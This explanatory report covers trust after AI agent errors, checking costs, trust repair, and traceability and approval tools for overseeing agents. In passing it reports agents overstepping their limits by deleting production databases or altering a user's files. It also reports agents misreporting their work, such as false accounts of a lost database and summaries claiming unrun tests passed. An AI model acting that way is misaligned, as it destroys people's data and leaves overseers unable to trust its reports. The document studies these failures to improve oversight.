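A second copy can be worth having. PocketOS's customers could rebuild their bookings only because Stripe, the calendars and the emails held some of the same information. But when two copies disagree, someone has to find out which is right. A private spreadsheet is particularly risky because colleagues don't know it exists. If the support manager corrects the bakery's ticket, the clerk's spreadsheet will still have the old status.

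A third response is to withdraw permissions. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports on interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, chatbots set up as a friend or partner, with added memory or tools. One participant's agent altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. When she found out, she restricted it to read-only access. The researchers observe that enforced limits tended to come only after something had gone wrong. They didn't verify these accounts, and a romantic companion is very different from a support desk, but some people in Mittal and colleagues' survey also restricted an agent after it had overstepped its authority. The support manager could similarly let the AI system suggest a status and have a person enter it. That prevents a repeat of the bakery's error, provided the person reads the ticket first,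 but it leaves staff with part of the work that the system was supposed to take over.

Finally, people may abandon the tool. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting app after nine months. The app counted items such as milk and syrups, but company sources said it often mislabelled them or missed bottles on the shelves. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, said that wrong counts led to wrong deliveries and that the app became less accurate over time. This resembles the bakery's case, where an automated system wrote a wrong number that a later step acted on. Starbucks called the change an operational decision to use a single way of counting, so lost trust may not have been the only reason.

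Neither founder gave up on AI after the deletions. Crane told ABC News of being "extremely bullish on AI" and still using it every day, and SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin kept using Replit after what Lemkin called "mega improvements". In two other cases, the errors kept recurring. The Starbucks app had been miscounting for months, and one of Feng and colleagues' participants switched from Claude to GPT after her agent kept choosing the wrong tools despite her corrections. These few cases suggest that small, recurring errors may drive people away more than one disaster does. But both founders also got their data back, which must have made it easier to carry on.

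### What the checking costs

Suppose the AI system saves the support desk three minutes on each of its 400 weekly tickets, or 20 hours a week. After the bakery's complaint, the manager has somebody check every status. Checking is a little quicker than doing the job from scratch, so it might take two minutes a ticket, or 13.3 hours a week, which leaves 6.7 hours of savings. The billing department no longer trusts the status column either, and rechecks 200 downstream items, mostly invoices, at two minutes each, which uses up the remaining 6.7 hours.

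| What staff check each week | Hours spent checking | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| One ticket in ten | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| Every ticket | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Every ticket and 200 downstream items | 20 | 0 |

The last row doesn't include the clean-up, so in a week with an error to repair, the company would have been better off without the system. The result depends heavily on how long each check takes. At one minute each, the same 600 checks take 10 hours, which leaves half the saving. At three minutes each, checking the tickets alone uses up all 20 hours.

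Checking both the tickets and the invoices makes sense at first, because the billing department has already sent invoices based on unchecked statuses. Once a person checks each status before billing uses it, rechecking the invoices for the same fault should find very little. The clerks may keep rechecking anyway, because nobody has told them about the new check or because they don't believe it works. The company may not notice the extra work, since the 20 hours count as a saving at the support desk while the 6.7 extra hours are spread across the billing department's week.

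## Why is lost trust slow and costly to rebuild?

After a crash, staff can watch the system run again and see that it works. A normal-looking ticket doesn't give them that evidence after a silent error, because the bakery's ticket looked normal too. A billing clerk may therefore keep rechecking invoices even after somebody has started to check the statuses. Somebody has to compare tickets with the facts to show that the system is working, and people tend to give each success much less weight than they gave the error.

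### Betting on an AI system's answers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2023) measured the monetary cost of this kind of distrust. They showed people 60 questions with fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Each question came with an answer from a simulated AI system and a percentage for how confident the system was. Participants decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision, then learned the truth and won or lost the bet.

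For the control group, the confidence figure was a useful guide throughout. The system was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five in a row that the system answered wrongly with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Those five answers were much like silent errors, because the high confidence suggested they were right.

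The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged the answers correctly 89% of the time. The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly, and its bets stayed low for the rest of the session. A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence, which are more like false alarms. Its bets fell less, but it earned almost as little afterwards, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

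The researchers then varied the number of confident errors from one to nine.

| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 | Earned after the errors (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 207 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 188 |
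| 3 | -0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 193 |
| 5 | -1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 158 |
| 7 | -1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | -0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 118 |

The drop after a single error could easily be due to chance. Three errors clearly lowered the bets, and more than five lowered them no further. So one wrong ticket may do little lasting damage, as long as people believe it is the only one.

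After question 40, the people who had seen five errors were again almost as good as the control group at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but they still bet less, 5.3 cents compared with the control group's 6.8. After the errors, they earned 49 cents less than the control group. The five wrong answers themselves could have lost them at most 50 cents, because bets were capped at 10 cents.

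Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. In another version, participants answered both trivia and mathematics questions, and the system made confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for the affected type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, for the type where the system had worked normally.

The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show what happens over months. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften strong distrust. The system also kept making mistakes after the five confident ones, though with low confidence, and it never explained what had gone wrong. But participants had the advantage of learning the right answer after every question, while a support manager learns it only by reading the ticket.

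### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Other experiments have found the same imbalance. Yu and colleagues had people use an automated aid to sort items from a production line into faulty and sound ones. Their trust in the aid fell more when it failed than it rose when it succeeded.

Love and colleagues, who describe that work, ran a similar test with 89 people. Participants estimated how much of a pattern was blue and how much orange, saw a computer's estimate, and then gave a final answer. At first the computer's advice was accurate, and people moved 57% of the way from their own estimate towards it. When the advice became unreliable, they moved only 32% of the way. Once it was as accurate as before, they moved 46% of the way, so they regained a little over half of the trust they had lost. Their remaining caution didn't help them, because their final answers were less accurate than at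 the start even though their first estimates had improved with practice.

Love and colleagues explain that someone who trusts the advice expects every estimate to be close to the truth, so a single bad miss contradicts that belief. A good estimate doesn't contradict distrust in the same way, because someone who distrusts the advice already expects a mixture of good and bad estimates.

In the earlier example of an update that may have damaged the AI system, one wrong ticket multiplied the odds of damage by ten, raising the probability from 10% to about 53%. A sound system gets 99% of tickets right and a damaged one gets 90%, so each correct ticket divides the odds by only 1.1. The manager needs about 24 correct tickets in a row to bring the probability back to 10%.

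This imbalance grows as systems improve. If a sound system gets 0.1% of statuses wrong and a damaged one 1%, an error still multiplies the odds that the system is damaged by ten, but it takes about 254 correct tickets to cancel it. Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly can therefore be a reasonable response to the evidence. Slow recovery becomes a bias when people stay cautious for longer than the evidence justifies, as Love and colleagues' participants seem to have done. People can also be slow to change their minds in either direction, as in Biswas and colleagues' study.

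Trust still doesn't have to decline over the years, because successes are usually far more common than failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) used a computer model in which each failure counted for more than each success, yet trust rose more than it fell in every scenario. But the simulated people trusted the robot most in a scenario where only a third of tasks succeeded, so the model may not predict real people's trust well.

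### Choosing the worse forecaster

The manager could respond to the bakery's ticket by giving the work back to the support staff. That would be a mistake if the staff made more errors than the AI system, and there is good evidence that people make this kind of mistake.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people made forecasts from real data, for example about how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model forecast the same results. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they chose in advance whether it would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some had watched the model make practice forecasts, some the human, some both, and some neither.

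The model forecast more accurately than people did in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The 741 people who watched both the model and the human were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching the human make larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

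Some of that lost confidence was probably deserved. The researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated, and its forecasts for the students then missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which would lower most people's expectations. But that error doesn't justify choosing a human who missed by about 27.

People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people whose work the algorithm could replace. At a support desk, those people are also the most likely to be checking the AI system's work. The aversion isn't fixed, though. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts a little.

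Those studies are about a decade old, and algorithms have since become a normal part of much office work. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether this changes how people judge mistakes. In two studies, 1,199 participants read about a test of either a human or an algorithm. In one scenario, a college's admissions process failed to identify 16 of 30 applicants who would never graduate. In the other, a factory's quality control missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The researchers told some participants that people had usually done this work for the past ten years, and told others that algorithms had.

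| Scenario | Who usually does the work | Seriousness of an algorithm's errors (1–6) | Seriousness of a person's errors (1–6) | Would still recommend the algorithm | Would still recommend the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 5.01 | 4.23 | 11% | 55% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19% | 18% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6% | 48% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 5.16 | 4.93 | 31% | 7% |

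Where algorithms were the norm, the preference for people disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other. But participants were only slightly more lenient towards the algorithm's errors. The gap between how serious they considered the algorithm's errors and a person's narrowed mainly because they judged the person's more harshly. Even in the most favourable case, only 31% would still have recommended the algorithm. A company whose staff are used to AI may therefore be less inclined to return to manual work after an error, but not much more forgiving of the error.

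People may also put less effort into working with a system that has failed. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played two games in which they moved boxes with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot began to fail in the second game. Those people trusted and liked the robot less, and became less dependable teammates themselves. If support workers reacted this way, they might stop writing clear notes for the AI system, which could then make more mistakes.

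### The price of 300 clean checks

Suppose the manager fixes the fault and wants to show that the AI system now gets fewer than 1% of tickets wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen tickets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the manager can rule out any error rate for which that chance is below 5%, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1%, the manager therefore has to check about 300 tickets and find no errors.

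| Checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Weeks at 20 checks a week | Hours at two minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 30 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 100 |

In those 15 weeks, the AI system will process 6,000 tickets. The 5,700 that nobody checks provide no evidence that the system is reliable, because a wrong status looks the same as a right one. If the system's errors always came with a warning, every ticket without one would count as correct, and the manager would have 300 correct results in less than a week without reading any tickets.

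Even a fairly good system will often fail this test. A system that gets four in 400 wrong, like the support desk's at the start, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error. The chance is about 22% with two wrong in 400, and about 74% with one in 1,000. If one error turns up, the manager needs about 475 checks in total to reach the same conclusion.

The results also apply only to the system the manager tested, and at the pace of recent releases, the model could easily change during a 15-week trial.

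The manager could do all 300 checks in one week, but they would still take ten hours and the sample would reflect only that week's problems. Starting with the known cause is often better. If 30 tickets a week contain a reply like "I'll try that tonight", reading all of them takes an hour and soon shows whether the fix works. The manager still needs some random checks to find undiscovered faults. The number depends on how serious a mistake would be. For tickets that don't lead to an invoice, an upper limit of 5% on the error rate might be good enough, and that takes only 60 checks.

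### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Apologizing takes much less work than doing 300 checks. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and say it usually takes the form of an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

The two researchers later tested all four kinds of repair in an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Each of the 240 participants worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then attempted one kind of repair. After three mistakes, none of the four had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. *When Robots Say No* suggests that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. The repairs may still have restored some trust, which may be enough for people to keep working with a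 system.

Findings from other experiments are mixed. A justification, a promise and a denial all worked in the robot game described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025). But Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies didn't always help in the 22 studies Esterwood reviewed that included a group with no repair. The results may differ partly because people see robots differently. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that some repairs may work better on people who believe a robot can feel emotions, and others on people who believe it can have intentions.

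An apology from an AI system is weak evidence about what the system will do next. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), an AI agent could apologise to another agent, compensate it, and still refuse to cooperate in the next round. A language model can write a sincere-sounding apology after every error, so an apology is not a reason to expect fewer errors.

The evidence that explanations help rebuild trust is stronger. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to help. Half of them saw only "I'm busy", while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end it had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation, but only to 6.21 without it. However, the robot had a good reason for refusing, and there was no such reason for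 what the AI system did with the bakery's ticket.

The content of the explanation also matters. According to *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people regained trust in a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity when they learned that it had made an error, but only in its ability when it explained that it had made a deliberate choice. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users generally preferred apologies that included an explanation, but disagreed about which kind suited cases where the chatbot had invented facts.

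With a true explanation, the support manager also knows which other tickets to read. But the explanation has to come from a source other than the agent, because the agent's own account may be false. Replit's agent, for example, gave a false answer about the lost database.

Denials and promises are riskier. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which a denial was sometimes worse than no repair at all, and a broken promise sometimes left people with less trust than a simpler repair would have. A language model's promise is especially easy to break, because the model may have no record of it the next time it runs unless somebody stores it or changes the model's instructions.

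### Repairs that change the system

A company can instead compensate the customer and change how the system works. For the bakery, that might mean refunding the support fee and letting the AI system mark a ticket as resolved only when the customer clearly says the fix worked.

Some evidence suggests that compensation helps rebuild trust. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust and then sent a message to repair it. Offering compensation worked best and made people more willing to work with the robot again. But a refund would mainly help regain the bakery owner's trust. The billing clerk, who didn't pay the fee, needs to know whether next week's statuses will be right.

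Changing the system addresses that concern more directly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of robots on construction-style tasks, recommends that a robot automatically switch to checking its work, or ask a person to confirm it, after repeated errors. In the study, as few as two errors made people less willing to give the robot more work. Esterwood similarly advises making sure a robot has mastered a new task before trying to regain anyone's trust.

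None of these experiments compared a good apology with correcting the fault, so the case for changing the system rests largely on reasoning. A change gives people grounds to expect different results, which an apology alone doesn't. The change still has to work, though, and the general instruction that Mostly Serious tried made little difference.

Changing the system also makes its old track record less relevant, because that record describes a slightly different system. The manager can gather new evidence quickly by running the changed system on old tickets whose correct status is already known. Testing it on 300 of them could give a first result the same day. That result may overstate the system's accuracy if staff designed the fix around the same tickets, and old tickets won't include every kind of message that customers send next month. The manager still needs to check new tickets at random,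 but can start with more confidence.

### When trust came back within minutes

Trust doesn't always recover slowly. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a driving simulator with a car that steered itself. They could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third, whether the failures came early or late in the drive.

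The researchers tracked trust among the 20 drivers whose car failed early. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the 15-minute drive was over. Trust took longer to rise than to fall, but the drivers stopped paying extra attention to the road almost as soon as the car was driving normally again.

These drivers could see the failure begin and end. Afterwards, they could check that the car was in its lane just by looking at the road. Nobody was hurt, and there were no earlier journeys to recheck. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, too, the people who were readier to delegate again after a failure often knew how to undo it. The support manager, by contrast, couldn't tell from the status column when the AI system started making mistakes, and can't tell from it when the system has stopped.

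## How can AI changes be made traceable, and does it help?

A company can make its AI system's changes *traceable*, so that people can see each change, find out who made it and why, and undo it. This gives the support manager more information than the status column does. Traceability tools clearly help staff clean up after an error, but the evidence that they help people notice the error is much weaker.

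### What each tool is for

| Tool | Question it answers | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | What is the system about to change? | A list of the tickets it intends to mark as resolved |
| Before-and-after comparison | What did it change? | Status: Pending, now Resolved |
| Log entry | Who changed it, when, and on what grounds? | The entry in the next table |
| Version history and undo | What did the record look like before, and can we restore it? | The ticket as it stood on Monday |
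| Delayed deletion | Can we still recover something the system deleted? | A deleted ticket that stays recoverable for some days |
| Check of the actual state | Is the record true? | A call to ask whether the bakery's tax rate is now right |

A preview can look the same on screen as a before-and-after comparison, but only the preview comes early enough to prevent the change. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, combines the two in a feature called staged changes. Abdelwahab explains that users can collect several changes, compare them with the current setup and discard the ones they don't want, and that nothing takes effect until they confirm.

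A log is also easy to confuse with a version history. If a log records only that an agent edited a file at 10:42, nobody can use it to restore the old text. A version history stores the old text but may not include the reason for the change.

When every record looks correct, only a check of the actual state can catch an error. In the earlier example of an employee back from leave, the agent quoted the updated record as evidence that the automatic reply was off. A comparison and a log would both have shown the change the agent meant to make, but a test email would have shown that the reply was still on.

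The information needed for such a check is often already available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors begin, reports that in 72% of failed runs, the agents had seen information that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, an agent checked the work and wrongly passed it. Sometimes the agent should have checked where a claimed fact came from, and sometimes whether the task being done was the one the user had asked for. Independent reviewers and fresh checks of the environment were the two kinds of control that reached most of the errors.

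### A log entry for the bakery's ticket

With a full log, the entry for the wrong status might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Ticket 20417, wrong tax rate on invoices |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:42 |
| Author | AI ticket system, version 3.2 (no human approval) |
| Old value | Status: Pending |
| New value | Status: Resolved |
| Source | Customer's email, Tuesday, 10:40: "Thanks, I'll try that tonight." |
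| Reason given | Customer confirmed that the fix worked |
| Used by | Call list (Thursday), invoice 8832 (Friday), monthly report |

Staff can use the old value to see what to restore and the time to see which later work to suspect. The "used by" line identifies the invoice, but it takes more effort to produce than the others because the billing software and every other downstream step have to record which status they read.

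Recording the source saves the most time. Without a log, the manager had to read all 4,000 tickets from the ten weeks, which took about 133 hours. With entries like this one, the manager can pick out the tickets that the AI system resolved after a reply such as "I'll try that". There are 30 of these a week, so the manager has 300 tickets to read, which takes ten hours. If the mistakes started with version 3.2, installed three weeks ago, the manager has only about 90 tickets to read, which takes three hours. The manager still needs random checks to find errors with other causes.

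In this entry, the reason contradicts the source, in which the owner promised to try the fix but didn't confirm anything. Anyone who reads both lines can see the mistake, but a log with only the reason would have made the wrong status look justified. The reason is the least reliable line because the AI system writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites research in which the reasoning a model stated differed from the process that produced its answer. The ticketing software should therefore fill in the other lines.

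The author line can also prevent a wrong diagnosis. In one part of a benchmark examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the final answer in almost half the runs came from the software running the agents rather than from an agent. Someone who blamed the agent for those answers would have tried to fix the wrong component.

Even a complete log would miss omissions like those in Mostly Serious's experiment, where the AI system left old values in place.

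### Railway's 48-hour window

Well before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* presented this grace period as protection against human slips. But it covered only deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing a project. If a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, the data was deleted immediately.

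One customer lost a storage volume this way on 13 April 2026 and asked for it back. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent. Eleven days later, PocketOS's agent used the same command.

Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. It now delays deleting backups too. According to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the data stays frozen during those two days, and administrators receive an email with a link that cancels the deletion. Under these rules, PocketOS's customers would probably still have found their bookings missing on Saturday morning, but PocketOS could have used the link to restore them instead of relying on a three-month-old backup.

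The email matters as much as the delay, because the 48 hours start when the agent deletes something, whether or not anyone notices. The bakery's owner found the wrong status six days after the AI system entered it. A deletion that went unnoticed that long would have outlasted Railway's window. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the software company Roboflow, describes a 30-day window, which would have been long enough. However, Roboflow's users can also empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that could still destroy the data.

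Delayed deletion can itself confuse people about the state of a record. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw a volume still on the list and reported that deletions weren't working. The deletions had worked, and meirelon had kept repeating them during the 48-hour wait. A clear label such as "queued for deletion" might have prevented this.

### Traceability and approval are separate

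Deletions on Railway don't need approval, but administrators are notified and can reverse them. A ticketing system could similarly change statuses without asking permission, while keeping a full log and the old values so that its changes are traceable.

A person can also approve changes that nobody can trace later. Suppose the manager sees "Update 400 tickets?" and clicks "Approve", and the software overwrites the old statuses without recording them. If the bakery complains, nobody can find out what its ticket's status was before or which message the system relied on.

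*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats these as separate design choices. It lists ways for people to oversee an agent, including previews of the plan, confirmation of single steps, a way to interrupt the agent, and a preference for reversible actions such as drafts. It suggests that logging and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk steps, while payments and deletions generally need a preview or approval first. A log wouldn't have stopped the bakery's invoice from going out, but a careful approval could have. Approval only helps if the approver notices the mistake, and researchers at Delft University of Technology tested how often people do.

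### People who checked an agent's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out step by step. One group could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The plans for three of the tasks had flaws.

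The table compares the group that could do neither with the group that could do both.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan (could do neither) | Right result (could do neither) | Right result (could do both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
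| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 86% of people in the first group trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was correct. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Half the plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score 50%. All four groups scored 50% or 51%, including the two that could edit. Approving each action didn't improve calibration either. In every group, about 65% of people's judgements of the final result were right.

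Some people did catch errors. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, compared with 10–13% of those who could split the step. For the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%, but most of the wrong itineraries remained.

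Editing also lowered success on the alarm-setting task, where the plan was already correct. People who could edit it succeeded 75–82% of the time, compared with 89–95% for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and approve got 56% right, compared with 54% for those who could do neither. Those who could do both also found the work more demanding and were less confident about it. The four groups didn't differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about trust in the agent.

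The plans misled people, He and colleagues suggest, because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. Even with a correct plan, 235 of 717 tasks ended with a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. A preview written in words shows what an agent intends, but the agent can still do something else. A preview of the exact change to each record, like Railway's, avoids part of that problem.

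The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study came out. Today's models would make fewer mistakes, though their plans might also be harder to fault. The participants were paid online workers who risked none of their own money. They couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started, so anyone who noticed a missing step after that couldn't add it.

### Do logs help people find errors?

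Raw logs are tedious to read. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the logs of 96 tasks that agents did on websites. Only three of the roughly 12 steps per task mattered for checking the answer. The others were mostly page loads, dead ends and failed attempts. The researchers built a tool that picks out the relevant pages and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same search filters applied. In a test with 14 people, those who completed their tasks correctly did so faster and with less effort using the tool. This doesn't show that people caught more errors. The tool also missed about one relevant page in seven.

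*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) looked at errors directly in three small studies with 12 people each. It used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. In the first study, one participant asked the agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the price of annual passes to an aquarium with the price of daily tickets. In six cases it couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three of those participants noticed.

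The second study compared three ways of summarising the steps. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of what the agent had done, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that the format also mattered, since several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

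For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared the result with the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary log | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect of the better display was that people who missed an error were more confident that there wasn't one. If the log wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick next to that requirement. A similar screen at the support desk could wrongly put a tick beside "customer confirmed the fix". Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which few managers would do for 400 tickets, and this may have hidden some of the display's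 benefit.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their review that too little explanation erodes trust and too much makes people less efficient, so adding more explanation to a log may not help.

### What an agent's summary leaves out

Many people read the agent's closing summary instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two in 5,851 sessions between programmers and coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and on average the summary mentioned about one action in eleven. More worryingly, when an agent departed from its original plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done.

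Some summaries also described work that the log did not show. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with a status check and showed no such step. The researchers suggest that software should flag any claimed result that no logged action could have verified. At the support desk, this would flag every ticket that the AI system resolved without a message from the customer confirming the fix.

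The sessions were all about programming, and most came from a single tool, Claude Code, so summaries of office work may leave out more or less. Even so, a summary is the wrong place to look for the details of a change, and developers don't routinely read full logs either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, whose oversight started well before the final review. They set limits in advance and made plans together with the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the same interviews as showing that developers rely on spot checks and rules of thumb.

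### When the automatic check passes

A check that doesn't depend on the agent's report should do better than a summary, as long as it covers the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the check doesn't cover the fault. Each of 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a fault that the check didn't cover. The instructions warned that the check tested only basic functions.

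People readily dealt with the faults that the check revealed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

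Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent faults, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but this is still one of the more encouraging results because the feedback came from the actual outcome and not from the agent. The effect of a visible failure wore off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a support manager who has just dealt with the bakery's ticket may likewise soon go back to skimming.

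According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on how well they corrected them. This fits the other experiments, in which better displays made people faster or more confident but not much better at finding errors.

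### Does undo make people more willing to delegate?

Neither the Delft study nor the Magentic-UI studies measured whether people would hand over more work afterwards, and neither tested an undo button for finished actions. Some Delft participants asked for an undo button in the plan editor, to recover from their own mistakes.

Two earlier studies make it plausible that being able to undo an AI's changes encourages people to delegate, but their evidence is indirect. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, it comes from a single participant's account of undoing an agent's changes with git. Dietvorst and colleagues' work concerns forecasts, which people could adjust before anything happened.

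Greater willingness to delegate would also have a drawback if people didn't catch more errors. A manager who knows that any status can be restored may read fewer tickets, and people can't use the undo button to fix a wrong ticket they haven't found.

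## When is slower, traceable assistance better than full automation?

A log and an undo button make a wrong change easier to repair, but someone still has to decide which changes a person should review before they take effect. Under *full automation*, no one reviews them first, so the AI system marks the bakery's ticket as resolved and the invoice follows on Friday. With slower assistance, the system proposes a change and a person approves it. This approval step is worthwhile when the errors people catch would have cost more than the time they spend reviewing. At the support desk, reviewing a few well-chosen tickets would probably save money, but reviewing all of them would probably cost more than it saved.

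### The case for slowing down

Automation saves time only if nobody has to do the work again. In the earlier weekly calculation, rechecking tickets and invoices used up all 20 hours the AI system had saved. Researchers worked on the trade-off between speed and checking long before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) set out when software should act and when it should ask. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user whether they wanted one, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

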